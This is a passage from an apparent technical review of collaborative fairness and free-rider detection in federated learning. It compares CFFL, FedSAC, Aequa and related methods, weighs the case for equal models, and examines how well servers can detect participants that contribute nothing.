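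Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, designed the first mechanism with a proof that it rewards contributions fairly and also makes honest data the best choice. They value data by

$$v(D) = \log p(T^* \mid D) - \log p(T^*)$$

where $T^*$ is a validation set that the participants never see. The formula measures how much more probable the model finds the validation set after learning from $D$. Duplicated records make a model overconfident, and on average this lowers the score. The same principle works for weather forecasters. If a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely, and her pay is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens, her best policy is to announce 70%.

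The reward in their mechanism is a Shapley value, or a closely related value, calculated from these scores. This reward depends on the other participants' data, so the proof has to assume that each participant believes the others are honest. It also assumes that everyone accepts the same statistical model and that nobody enters under several names. Under those assumptions, no participant can raise its expected reward by changing its data in a way that changes the model.

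The result applies to Bayesian models, which assign a probability to every possible setting of their parameters. Most federated learning uses neural networks with a single setting, and Sim, Fan and colleagues leave models of this kind to later work. Their mechanism again depends on a mediator who can evaluate the combined data.

### CFFL

A server in federated learning sees only updates, so it cannot add noise to anyone's data. Lyu, Xu and Wang's method, Collaborative Fair Federated Learning (CFFL), varies how much of the combined update each participant gets back. Participants start from the same parameters, and their models then drift apart. A round has five steps:

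1. Each participant trains its own model and uploads its changes, either all of them or only the largest tenth.
2. The server adds each upload to a model and measures that model's accuracy on a validation set. For full uploads it uses its own copy of the participant's model. For partial ones it uses an auxiliary model that it never sends out.
3. It divides each accuracy by the sum of all the accuracies to get $x$, and computes $\sinh(\alpha x)$. The punishment factor $\alpha$ is 5.
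4. It averages the result with the participant's earlier reputation and rescales the reputations to add up to 1. It then removes anyone whose reputation is below a third of an equal share.
5. It sends each remaining participant part of the combined update, starting with the largest changes. The size of the part depends on the participant's reputation and its amount of data. The server subtracts the participant's own contribution so that it does not count twice.

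The hyperbolic sine, $\sinh$, is almost a straight line near zero and climbs steeply further out, so it widens the gaps between participants. If A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the validation set, one round gives:

| | Validation accuracy | $x$ | $\sinh(5x)$ | Single-round reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6.05 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.44 | 4.56 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

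With three participants, the threshold is a third of a third, or 0.11, so C is far below it. B's accuracy is 89% of A's, but its reputation is only 75% of A's. If they have equal amounts of data, A gets the whole combined update and B gets three quarters of it. The punishment weakens in larger groups because each $x$ shrinks and $\sinh$ becomes nearly linear. In a group of twenty, with the same accuracies, B's reputation would be about 89% of A's.

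Lyu, Xu and Wang tested CFFL on handwritten digits and on census records, which they used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used 5, 10 and 20 participants, with very unequal amounts of data. They scored fairness as the correlation between participants' standalone and final accuracy, multiplied by 100. CFFL scored between 96 and 100 on the digits and between 80 and 99 on the census records, while FedAvg scored between −50 and 60.

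The accuracy results are less favourable. The table shows the highest accuracy, in per cent, that any participant reached, and that participant's accuracy when training alone. The CFFL figures are for partial uploads.

| Task and participants | Alone | CFFL | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 | 90.30 | 91.83 | 93.62 |
| Digits, 10 | 90.88 | 93.00 | 95.32 |
| Digits, 20 | 90.64 | 93.25 | 96.26 |
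| Census, 5 | 81.93 | 81.96 | 82.58 |
| Census, 10 | 82.31 | 82.63 | 83.14 |
| Census, 20 | 82.07 | 82.72 | 83.16 |

In every row of the results, the best participant would have had a better model under FedAvg, which gives everyone the same model, than under CFFL, though Lyu, Xu and Wang call the two methods' accuracy comparable. With twenty participants on the digit dataset, the best one gained 2.6 points from CFFL and would have gained 5.6 from FedAvg. A large bank might still accept this to stay ahead of its competitors, but a hospital that only wants accurate predictions would not.

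The researchers also added one free-rider that uploaded random values, the easiest fake to catch, and CFFL always removed it early on. With partial uploads, the server scores a participant by adding its changes to the auxiliary model, so an upload of zeros would get the same score as the auxiliary model. Once training was under way, a free-rider that sent zeros might look about as useful as an honest participant. Lyu, Xu and Wang did not report testing this.

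### Giving out parts of one model

Several later methods also send participants different amounts of the combined update. CGSV (2021) sets the amounts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the direction of a participant's update matches that of the combined update. Averaging works best when everyone starts from the same model, which is a problem for all such methods. In *FedSAC*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by giving each participant part of one shared network.

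Their server first measures each neuron's importance by setting its parameters to zero and recording how much the loss on a validation set rises. It then turns participant $i$'s contribution $c_i$ into a reputation proportional to $e^{\beta c_i}$, with the top contributor at 100%. The server gives each participant neurons, starting with the least important, until their combined importance matches the participant's reputation. A weak contributor therefore gets many unimportant neurons, which keeps most of the network in training. When participants return their parts, the server averages each parameter over the participants that had it.

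The operator's choice of $\beta$ has a large effect. If A, B and C have contributions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, B gets neurons carrying 74% of the total importance and C gets 9% when $\beta = 3$. With $\beta = 10$, B's share drops to 37% and C's to almost zero. Wang and colleagues used values between 1 and 25, depending on the task.

FedSAC was tested with ten participants on three image collections, each split in five ways. Its fairness scores ranged from 95.7 to 99.7, and in all fifteen tests its best participant did better than under FedAvg, by between 0.1 and 2.3 percentage points. If these results hold up, FedSAC avoids a problem with CFFL, where giving participants unequal models left the top contributor worse off.

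The fairness scores are partly circular, however. Wang and colleagues set the rewards of every method they compared according to standalone accuracy, then scored fairness by how well the rewards correlated with that same accuracy. The tests show that FedSAC can hand out models in a chosen order of quality, but not that a server could work out the order itself or recognise a participant that lied about its standalone accuracy.

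*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) uses a network that still works when the operator narrows it, with accuracy falling gradually as the width shrinks. Participants train the full network together, varying the width from step to step. At the end, each participant receives a version whose width matches its contribution. The scheme works with any way of measuring contributions, and all participants begin each round from the same starting point.

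However, participants need the full network to train it, so C could keep a copy. Tastan and colleagues therefore assume that each participant trains inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. They criticise an earlier method for occasionally sending everyone the full model, which helps free-riders, but their own method sends it in every round and relies on the hardware to keep it hidden.

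### What a fairness score of 100 can hide

Nearly all these results use the correlation between standalone and final accuracy, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line but not how steep that line is. Suppose participants A, B and C have standalone accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10%, and receive models that reach 92.0%, 91.9% and 91.2%. The correlation is exactly 1, even though each additional ten points of standalone accuracy raises final accuracy by only 0.1 points. C, the free-rider, receives a model that is 0.8 points less accurate than A's but 81.2 points more accurate than the one C could train alone.

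Wang and colleagues noticed the same problem. In their example, rewards of 99, 99.2 and 99.3 for contributions of 1, 9 and 11 score 98.97 out of 100. They add a condition that each reward be higher than the participant's contribution and lower than the midpoint between that contribution and the best reward. With a best model of 94%, this would keep B's reward between 80% and 87% and C's between 10% and 52%. Read literally, the top contributor can never meet the condition, because its reward, which is the best one, would have to be both higher and lower than its standalone accuracy. The scores they report are still plain correlations.

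The correlation can also reach 1 when collaboration hurts the stronger participant. *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) describes two participants that reach 60% and 80% accuracy alone and receive models with 70% and 70.1% accuracy. The correlation is 1, even though the stronger participant loses almost ten points. With only two participants, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless their accuracies are equal before or after collaboration.

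Comparisons with FedAvg are even harder to interpret. The correlation is undefined when all participants have the same model, so researchers first have to make the models differ slightly. Wang and colleagues did this by letting each participant train a little longer on its own data at the end, and FedAvg's scores then ranged from −20 to 85. Such scores depend more on how the researchers created the differences than on FedAvg's rule of giving everyone the same model.

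Tastan and colleagues considered correlating contributions with gains in accuracy instead. They rejected the idea because strong participants have so little room to improve that the correlation would usually be negative. They report the average gain and the spread of the gains, aiming for a high average and a low spread. These measures reveal the participant that lost ten points, but they don't account for contribution. If A, B and C each gained four points, the spread would be zero, the best possible value, although C had contributed nothing.

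Standalone accuracy is also a narrow measure of what a participant contributes. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) used Shapley values to estimate each participant's contribution to three other properties of the model: how well it handles noisy data, how well it resists inputs designed to fool it, and how equally it treats demographic groups. No participant ranked first on every property, and the properties were largely independent of each other. A ranking by accuracy could therefore give a poor model to the participant that did most to make the shared model robust.

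### Retests on new data

*Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) retested the earlier methods with a different kind of network and evaluated each participant's model on that participant's own data. The table compares fairness scores from the two papers for ten participants with very unequal amounts of data.

| Method and task | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
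|---|---|---|
| CFFL, ten-category photographs | 94 | 46 |
| FedSAC, ten-category photographs | 99 | 62 |
| CFFL, pictures of clothing | 91 | 34 |
| FedSAC, pictures of clothing | 96 | 28 |

The set-ups differ too much to say which figures are right, but the scores near 100 that Wang and colleagues obtained clearly depend on their set-up.

Yu and colleagues also used the health records of 259,480 patients to predict pancreatic cancer, treating each US state as a participant. FedSAC scored 71 for fairness and CFFL scored 53. Average accuracy was 68.3% with FedSAC and 69.6% with CFFL, both lower than the 70.4% the states averaged when each trained alone. FedAvg was also slightly less accurate than training alone, at 70.1%.

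FedAKD, the researchers' own method, did best, with a fairness score of 78 and an average accuracy of 71.2%. On the two image tasks it scored between 71 and 90. Each participant keeps a personal model and trains it partly to imitate the global model. The participant then trains a copy of the global model on the examples that its personal model gets right, and uploads that copy for ordinary averaging.

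FedAKD's server sends the full global model to every participant in every round, so C would receive it just as it does under FedAvg. FedAKD scores well because participants that do well alone also end up with better personal models. This may be partly because some participants' data are easier to predict, both before and after training together. Even FedAvg scored 88 in one of the clothing tests, above both CFFL and FedSAC.

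Some recent work uses "collaborative fairness" to mean something else. *CoRe-Fed* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng, 2026) adjusts how much weight each participant's update gets in the average, partly by giving more weight to participants that have taken part less often, but everyone still receives the same model.

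## The case for giving everyone the same model

Every scheme that rewards contribution gives some honest participants a worse model than the group could have given them. Annapareddy, Preston and Fox (2023) report in *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare* that some researchers instead pursue fairness by giving everyone the same rewards, whatever they contributed. Which approach participants prefer may depend on what they stand to gain. Xu, Nanda and Liang (2023) write in *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Fair Participation in Federated Learning* that participants with abundant resources typically favour rewards for contribution, while those with few want a model that is equally useful to all.

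### The cost of a weaker copy

If a better model already exists and copying it is free, sending someone a worse one wastes value. This argument is reconstructed here from the non-rivalry of models, but its premise appears in medical research. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that praises federated learning for expanding to new hospitals "at almost no additional cost".

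In the three-party example, the formula of Sim, Zhang and colleagues with an exponent of 0.53 gives B a model with 84% accuracy, although the group has a model with 94% accuracy. B therefore makes 160 mistakes per 1,000 images instead of 60, and giving B the worse model does not make A's model more accurate.

If A and B are rival banks, A may gain part of what B loses through its mistakes, but borrowers whom B wrongly turns down still lose. The argument for giving everyone the same model is stronger for hospitals in different cities, which hardly compete for patients.

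### Resources and effort

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, describe two reasons a hospital might have little data to contribute. If the hospital is small and poorly funded, they consider similar accuracy for everyone a reasonable goal. If it made less effort than an equally well-funded partner, they consider rewarding the larger contributor a reasonable goal.

A small contribution can come from a participant that has little data or from one that withholds it, and the server receives the same thing in both cases. Lin and colleagues use contribution as a stand-in for resources because they can observe only contribution, so rewarding it may amount to rewarding wealth. A clinic that trains on 900 of its 1,000 scans has arguably tried harder than a hospital that trains on 5,000 of its 100,000, but the hospital ranks first by any measure of quantity.

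In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers and criticised collaborative fairness methods for giving degraded models to "low contributors" without considering whether those participants face structural barriers.

*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies four theories of justice to three hospitals in one network, without arguing that any theory is best. Strict egalitarianism calls for similar results everywhere, utilitarianism for the highest total benefit, and Rawls's difference principle for the best outcome for the worst-off. The fourth theory, desert, ties rewards to each hospital's contribution. If copies are free and nobody would leave, the first three favour giving B the 94% model, and only desert can justify the weaker one.

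### Patients of small hospitals

Contribution-based rewards depend on what each institution contributes, but in medicine it is patients who depend on the model. Taik and colleagues argue that rewarding a hospital with a poor model harms its patients. Hatherley and colleagues likewise warn against incentives that punish patients for behaviour they neither knew about nor controlled.

Small hospitals may also lose the most without a shared model. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated four hospitals that shared one model. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points in Cleveland (242 patients), 6.5 in Hungary (205), 9.5 in Long Beach (160) and 8.4 in Switzerland (98). These samples are tiny. Even if the test covered every Swiss patient, 8.4 points is only about eight people.

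Research on collaborative fairness also offers little evidence about real hospitals. Of the 26 papers on the subject that Taik and colleagues reviewed, only one included experiments on data relevant to its intended application.

### Rare data

Taik and colleagues also argue that contribution scores tend to favour participants whose data follow the dominant pattern, so participants with rare or minority data get low scores even though the model may need those data to work for everyone. Xu and colleagues agree that such participants' contributions are hard to quantify.

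The scoring rule of Lin and colleagues can give a low score to a participant the group needs. It multiplies each number in a participant's update by the matching number in the group's average update, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the participant's share of the data. Suppose ten hospitals have equal amounts of data. Nine of them raise one parameter by 1. The tenth, which has the only scans of a rare disease, raises a different parameter by 1. The average update is 0.9 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. Each of the nine scores 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the tenth scores 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Each of the nine therefore scores nine times as much as the tenth, even though the group could easily spare one of the nine and cannot replace the tenth. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, which also rewards agreement with the group.

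Equal rewards can be closer to merit than rewards based on a poor measure of it. *Federated Inference* (2026) studied participants that combine the predictions of already trained models, and rewarded them for confidence or for agreement with the group. When the participants' data differed greatly, these rewards were sometimes further from their true merit than equal rewards.

The argument from rare data supports better measurement of contributions as much as it supports equal models. If a server could value the rare scans correctly, a contribution-based rule might give the tenth hospital the best model.

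### Egalitarian and proportional fairness

Donahue and Kleinberg turned the contrast between their hospitals into two definitions. A group satisfies $\lambda$-egalitarian fairness if, for every pair of participants,

$$\frac{err_i}{err_j} \le \lambda$$

where $err_i$ is participant $i$'s expected error on its own population. If $\lambda = 1$, all errors are equal. A group satisfies $\alpha$-proportional fairness if, whenever $i$ has no more data than $j$,

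$$err_i \le \alpha\,\frac{n_j}{n_i}\,err_j$$

Proportional fairness only sets an upper limit on the error of the participant with less data, so equal errors satisfy it too. With $\alpha = 1$, a participant with a fifth as much data as another may have up to five times the error. Donahue and Kleinberg write that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible, which would be true if proportional fairness required errors to be exactly inversely proportional to data and participants had different amounts.

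To find out which errors occur, they analysed a simple task in which each participant estimates an average for its own population, such as a town's daily number of coronavirus cases. If two participants with $n_s$ and $n_\ell$ measurements share one weighted average, the smaller one's expected squared error is

$$err_s = \frac{\mu}{n_s+n_\ell} + 2\sigma^2\left(\frac{n_\ell}{n_s+n_\ell}\right)^2$$

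Here $\mu$ is the variance of a single measurement and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true averages across populations. The first term shrinks as the participants pool more data. The second is the error added by using an estimate that comes largely from someone else's population. For the larger participant, $n_s$ replaces $n_\ell$ in the numerator of the second term. A participant that works alone has an error of $\mu$ divided by its number of measurements.

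Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with $\mu = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and six measurements for the smaller participant:

| Larger participant's measurements | Smaller: alone | Smaller: shared | Larger: alone | Larger: shared | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 1.03 |

Both participants receive the same estimate, but the one with more data has a much lower error because the weighted average lies closer to its own population. Giving everyone the same model can therefore still favour large contributors. All errors are equal only when the populations are identical ($\sigma^2 = 0$).

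Donahue and Kleinberg point out that the larger participant in the last row would do better alone. The smaller one would too. Under the formula, both members of any pair break even at the same point, so if they care only about accuracy, neither has a reason to leave while the other still gains.

They proved three general results for this setting:

- If the largest participant has at most $c\mu/\sigma^2$ measurements, nobody's error is more than $2c+1$ times anyone else's. In the first row $c$ is 2, so the limit is 5, and the actual ratio is 3.2.
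- If no member of a group would do better alone, sharing one model always gives $\alpha \le 1$.
- If each participant instead receives its own weighted average, with the weights that suit it best, $\alpha \le 1$ holds in every group.

The ratio of 5 also applies to a free-rider. As the smaller participant's data shrink to nothing, its error approaches 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the contributor, because it is using the contributor's estimate on a different population.

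In a voluntary group with one shared model, errors fall between equal and proportional, and nobody has to weaken a model to give large contributors an advantage. The results also hold for linear regression with plenty of data, but they don't cover neural networks, and they depend on the number of measurements, not their quality.

### Better models sooner, equal models later

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*. They were worried about a "rich get richer" effect, in which participants with better data receive better models, the gap widens, and those with fewer resources lose interest in taking part, so the group loses their data. Their method gives large contributors the current model more often during training, while everyone can still reach the same model in the end.

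Training has two phases. In the first, everyone trains in every round and receives the current model, while the server scores the updates and averages the scores over time. When a statistical test no longer detects a change in the averages, the server freezes them. In the experiments, the first phase lasted about a fifth as long as the second.

In the second phase, the server makes $k$ random draws per round. In each draw, participant $i$ comes up with probability

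$$p_i = \frac{e^{\psi_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\psi_j/\beta}}$$

where $\psi_i$ is its frozen score and $\beta$ is the equalising coefficient. Participants that come up receive the current model, train it and upload their updates, while the others keep an older copy. A large $\beta$ makes the probabilities nearly equal, and a small one favours high scorers.

Participant $i$ is selected at least once in a round with probability $q_i = 1-(1-p_i)^k$, so their copy of the model is on average $(1-q_i)/q_i$ rounds old. Lin and colleagues give $(1-q_i)/q_i^2$, which is too high because they use the probability that a copy is at least a certain age instead of the probability that it is exactly that age. The error does not change which participants get fresher models.

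Suppose there are 30 participants and 12 draws, and half the participants score 0.038 while the other half score 0.028. These scores are in the range found in the experiments. The first two columns below give the average age of the participants' copies. The other three columns give the researchers' measurements with noisy data. Fairness is the correlation between the noise in a participant's data and the participant's loss during training, where 1 is the best score. Spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across participants.

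| $\beta$ | Age in rounds, low scorers | Age in rounds, high scorers | Fairness, digits | Fairness, photographs | Spread in points, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/350 | 42 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 1/150 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1/50 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Lin and colleagues recommend values from 1/150 to 1, but at 1 hardly any reward for contribution is left.

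They call the long-run result asymptotic equality. Everyone has some chance of receiving the current model in every round, so nobody falls behind forever. They proved that if the lowest scorer's delay is at most of the same order as the training time, everyone reaches a good model in a number of rounds of that order. One participant may still take several times as long as another, since times of the same order can differ by a constant factor.

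#### The experiments

The main experiments had 30 participants and ran for up to 150 rounds. The researchers added noise to between none and 90% of each participant's data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the course of training, with $\beta = 1/150$:

| Task | Weakest participant: alone | Weakest: their method | Strongest participant: alone | Strongest: their method | FedAvg average |
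|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 27.9 | 60.3 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| Ten-category photographs | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| Images of bowel tissue | 13.1 | 29.8 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.5 |
| Share trading | 51.5 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

Even the strongest participants usually did better with the method than alone, and the weakest ended up about a point or less behind them. Fairness scores on these tasks and a fifth, forecasting electricity demand, ranged from 0.38 to 0.68, compared with −0.03 to 0.14 for FedAvg. One exception was the trading data when the noise was in the labels, where the strongest participant reached 58.7% alone but only 56.6% with the method.

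The researchers also tested groups of five participants that learned to play three Atari games, with noise in either the images or the rewards. Participants with cleaner data scored higher in five of the six tests. The exception was Space Invaders with noisy images, where those with noisier data did slightly better.

Pursuing equality alone can make results worse. A rival method, qFFL, gives more weight to participants with high losses. On the digits, its weakest and strongest participants both ended up with 10.1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Hatherley and colleagues warn about this kind of "leveling down", in which a system becomes more equal by getting worse for those who were doing well. Sending everyone the best available model avoids this problem.

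The accuracy gains over FedAvg are not good evidence for contribution-based rewards themselves, because two other differences could have improved the model. All 30 participants trained in every round of the first phase, compared with 12 under FedAvg, and the second phase drew more often on clean data. Training also stopped early, with a best final accuracy of 22% on the photographs in a further test, so the experiments provide little evidence about equality between fully trained models. And because the simulated participants could not leave, the experiments did not measure whether the rich-get-richer effect drives weaker ones away.

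#### What the compromise gives up

Getting the model a few rounds early is a temporary reward. It is valuable to a share trader, but it will not satisfy a bank that wants a lasting lead over its competitors.

Lin and colleagues also assume that participants are honest. They expect organisations to protect their reputations, so they drop the condition that a participant who contributes nothing should get nothing. A free-rider would receive the current model in every round of the first phase. If it then scored zero while 29 others scored 0.034, its copy in the second phase would be about 400 rounds old on average with $\beta = 1/150$, but only 13 rounds old with $\beta = 1/50$.

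Participants could also train honestly until the server freezes the scores and then send zeros. Lin and colleagues show that this backfires if a participant has to guess when the first phase ends, since stopping too soon lowers its score. But the server includes everyone in the first phase and only some participants in the second, so a participant can tell that the scores are frozen the first time it is left out.

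### Honest small contributors and cheats

One can believe that an honest small contributor deserves the full model without believing that a cheat does. The arguments from limited resources and rare data support giving the full model to B, but not to C, which has no data and did no training. Taik and colleagues similarly regard free-riding as a security problem and criticise researchers for treating protection against it as a matter of fairness.

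A defender of equal models can therefore expel C or charge it for access and still give A and B the same 94% model. The formula of Sim, Zhang and colleagues comes close to this rule when its exponent is just above zero.

This rule requires the operator to decide whether each participant trained honestly, but not to rank the honest ones. However, if the operator wrongly expels B, B goes back to its own 80% model. Taik and colleagues warn that participants with unusual data are especially at risk of being wrongly expelled. They also warn that collaborative fairness methods often present penalties for low contributors as just, which leaves little room to question them.

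In medicine, charging hospitals that cheat may be better than expelling them. Their patients are as blameless as those of poor hospitals, so Hatherley and colleagues' objection applies to them too. A fee would penalise the hospital and leave its patients with the better model.

A hospital that honestly trains on 100 of its 100,000 scans is a harder case. It isn't strictly a free-rider, but it can't claim to lack resources. A group could set a minimum contribution based on each member's resources and give the same model to everyone who meets it.

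### If large contributors leave

The main objection to giving everyone the same model is that the participants with the best data may leave. *FedRandom* (2026) describes this as a risk whenever they expect unfair rewards. Xu and colleagues expect contribution-based rewards to be more common where a model depends heavily on a few contributors.

In the three-party example, A will stay even though B gains more, provided A cares only about its own accuracy and training takes few resources. If B is a competitor, A may prefer to keep its ten-point lead.

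| Outcome | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A stays and both get the same model | 94% | 94% |
| A stays and B gets a weaker model | 94% | 84% |
| A leaves | 90% | 80% |

If A would stay anyway, weakening B's model only does harm. But if A would otherwise leave, both are better off when B gets a weaker model than when they train apart, so utilitarianism and Rawls's principle also favour unequal rewards. A threat to leave is believable from a large bank whose rivals are in the group. It is much less believable in a network such as the US Veterans Health Administration, the example in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, because one organisation runs all the hospitals and can ask them to train together.

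## Can the server tell who contributed?

Rewarding large contributors and expelling cheats both require the server to know who trained. FedAvg doesn't check this, and it averages invented numbers the same way it averages real updates. Giving everyone the same weight, as Nakamura does, limits the damage from false declarations but doesn't show who trained.

To check whether a participant contributed, the server needs something to compare their update with, such as the other updates, earlier global models, its own labelled examples, or a proof from the participant. The checks below assume that the server can read each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, would prevent this.

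### Looking for odd updates

Lin, Du and Liu treated free-riders as outliers. If 99 of 100 participants train honestly, their updates should share patterns that a fake lacks. They first tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, which should rebuild ordinary updates well and odd ones badly. But when they tested it with one free-rider sending random numbers, the fake had the smallest rebuilding error of all 100 updates, probably because its numbers varied less than the honest ones and were easier to reproduce.

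DAGMM, a detector that adds a statistical model of typical updates to the autoencoder, did catch the random numbers, but it missed a free-rider that sent back the global model's last change early in training, when the server was applying only a small part of each average update. The numbers sent back were unusually small in those runs, so the researchers also gave the detector each update's standard deviation. The new version, STD-DAGMM, caught a single free-rider whichever kind of fake update it sent.

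With 20 free-riders among the 100 participants, every threshold either missed some free-riders or flagged some honest participants. Detection got worse as the number of free-riders rose, probably because the detector learns what is typical from the same updates it is checking. When a fifth of those updates are fake, they shift what the detector treats as typical.

In another test, participants joined only some of the rounds, and the detectors caught all 20 free-riders. The last two models a free-rider had received were then several rounds apart, so the difference between them was much larger than an honest update. However, these free-riders did not add noise to hide the difference, and all the experiments used handwritten digits and a small two-layer network.

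#### A detector that simulates the fakes

Nakamura's detector, S2-WEF, requires each participant to upload a table along with its model. For each parameter in one layer of the network, the table records how many local training steps changed it by more than the average. Chen, Li and colleagues proposed these tables in 2022, but their detector added them up over all rounds, so a participant could train honestly for two rounds and then stop, and its early record would protect it for some time.

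S2-WEF checks each round separately. The server has all the past global models, so it can simulate the table a free-rider would produce by resending the last change. It then looks for participants whose tables resemble the simulated one or differ from everyone else's.

Nakamura reports F1 scores, which combine the share of fakes that a detector catches (recall, $R$) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision, $P$):

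$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The main experiments had ten participants, one of which began free-riding in the third round. Nakamura tested 40 settings, combining four datasets, even and uneven splits of the data, and five kinds of fake update. S2-WEF had a mean F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.86 in the other. For comparison, a detector that catches every fake but is wrong in one alarm out of ten scores 0.95. The 0.86 came mainly from one of five repeated runs, in which an honest participant's table happened to resemble the simulated fake.

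Earlier detectors did much worse in some settings. The table shows F1 scores for detecting a free-rider that resends the last change. The middle column shows the detector from Chen, Li and colleagues without its running total.

| Task and split of the data | STD-DAGMM | Tables without running total | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, even | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Census records, even | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
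| Ten-category photographs, uneven | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Hundred-category photographs, uneven | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The comparison may be unfair to STD-DAGMM, because it has to learn from honest updates beforehand, and Nakamura divided the data among the participants differently for that training than for the test.

S2-WEF relies on an honest majority because it compares each participant with the group's median. If more than half the group were free-riding, the median would reflect the free-riders' behavior and the honest participants would look like outliers. S2-WEF scored above 0.95 with up to four free-riders among ten participants.

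#### False alarms when nobody cheats

In runs without free-riders, S2-WEF wrongly flagged honest participants 8.8% of the time on the census records and 9.7% on the photographs. The F1 scores don't reflect this, because every run used to calculate them included a free-rider. On the photographs, the reported precision implies about three false alarms in an 80-round run with one free-rider, while the 9.7% rate implies about 78 in a run of the same length without one.

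The detector's rules partly explain the difference. One of its thresholds is always slightly below the highest deviation score in the group, so the participant with that score exceeds it even when everyone is honest. S2-WEF raises an alarm only if the group also splits into two clear clusters, but that sometimes happens by chance.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Nakamura's server leaves a flagged participant out of that round's average but still sends it the global model. When every participant was honest, the detector lowered accuracy on the photographs by only 0.2 percentage points, well within random variation. Expelling participants at the first alarm would be much harsher. If alarms hit participants at random, fewer than one honest participant in a thousand would remain after 80 rounds. In practice, the alarms would probably hit the same few participants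 with unusual data repeatedly.

Free-riders can also design updates to evade a particular detector, so good results against known fakes may not carry over to new ones.

A participant who trains on very little data can also contribute little more than a free-rider. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* simulated groups of five in which one participant copied a very small amount of data until it matched the group's average amount. A score based only on the amount of data would miss this. The paper's scores, which come from the updates alone, generally identified the participant. Early in training, they were less reliable and led to some false alarms.

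### Testing updates on a validation set

The server can test whether a participant's update helps, rather than how the participant made it. As in CFFL, it adds the update to a model and measures accuracy on a validation set. This catches participants that submit random numbers, and Lin, Du and Liu expect it to catch those that train on unrelated data too.

Someone has to supply the validation set, but hospitals that could pool labelled scans for testing would have less need for federated learning. *Redefining Contributions* (Tastan, Fares and colleagues, 2024) points out that a set that is fair to every participant is hard to build when their data differ greatly. Public or synthetic examples avoid the privacy problem but may not resemble any participant's patients. If one participant supplies the set, it gains influence over everyone's scores.

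A free-rider can pass the test by resending the previous round's change, because that change often improves the model again. Suppose a parameter is 0.16 away from its best value and honest training halves the distance in each round. After one round, the error is 0.08. In the next round, an honest participant returns a value with an error of 0.04, while a free-rider that repeats the previous step of 0.08 reaches the best value and gets the higher score. Training is less regular in real networks, but Lin, Du and Liu also expect resent changes to pass such tests, because the model changes so little from round to round after the start of training.

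Late in training, the server may be unable to tell even an unchanged copy of the global model from an honest update. Suppose it compares two models on 1,000 examples, and there are 20 examples that only one of the two gets right. Chance alone will then typically make their accuracies differ by about half a percentage point. An honest update may improve the model by less than that in one round.

Honest participants with unusual data can fail the test. Suppose 1% of the validation scans show a rare disease, and one hospital has the only training scans of it. Its update raises accuracy on those validation scans from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.6 points to overall accuracy. If the update also lowers accuracy on all the other scans by one point, overall accuracy falls by about 0.4 points. The server would score the hospital as harmful, even though the group can't train a model to recognize the disease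 without it.

Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, tested CFFL on ten participants who had equal amounts of data, covering anywhere from one digit to all ten. The best model any participant received was 44% accurate, while the strongest participant could have reached 92% by training alone. The validation scores may not be the only cause of the low accuracy, since CFFL also lets the participants' models drift apart, but the result is a reason not to use CFFL when participants have very different data.

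### Comparing the directions of updates

A server without a validation set can check whether each update points the same way as the rest. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two updates and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the updates, so scaling an update up doesn't change its score. Suppose the group's combined update to two parameters is (3, 4). An update of (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 to it, (4, 3) has 0.96, (4, −3) has 0, and (−3, −4) has −1.

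Xu and Lyu built a reputation system on this measure, called Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL). In each round, the server does the following:

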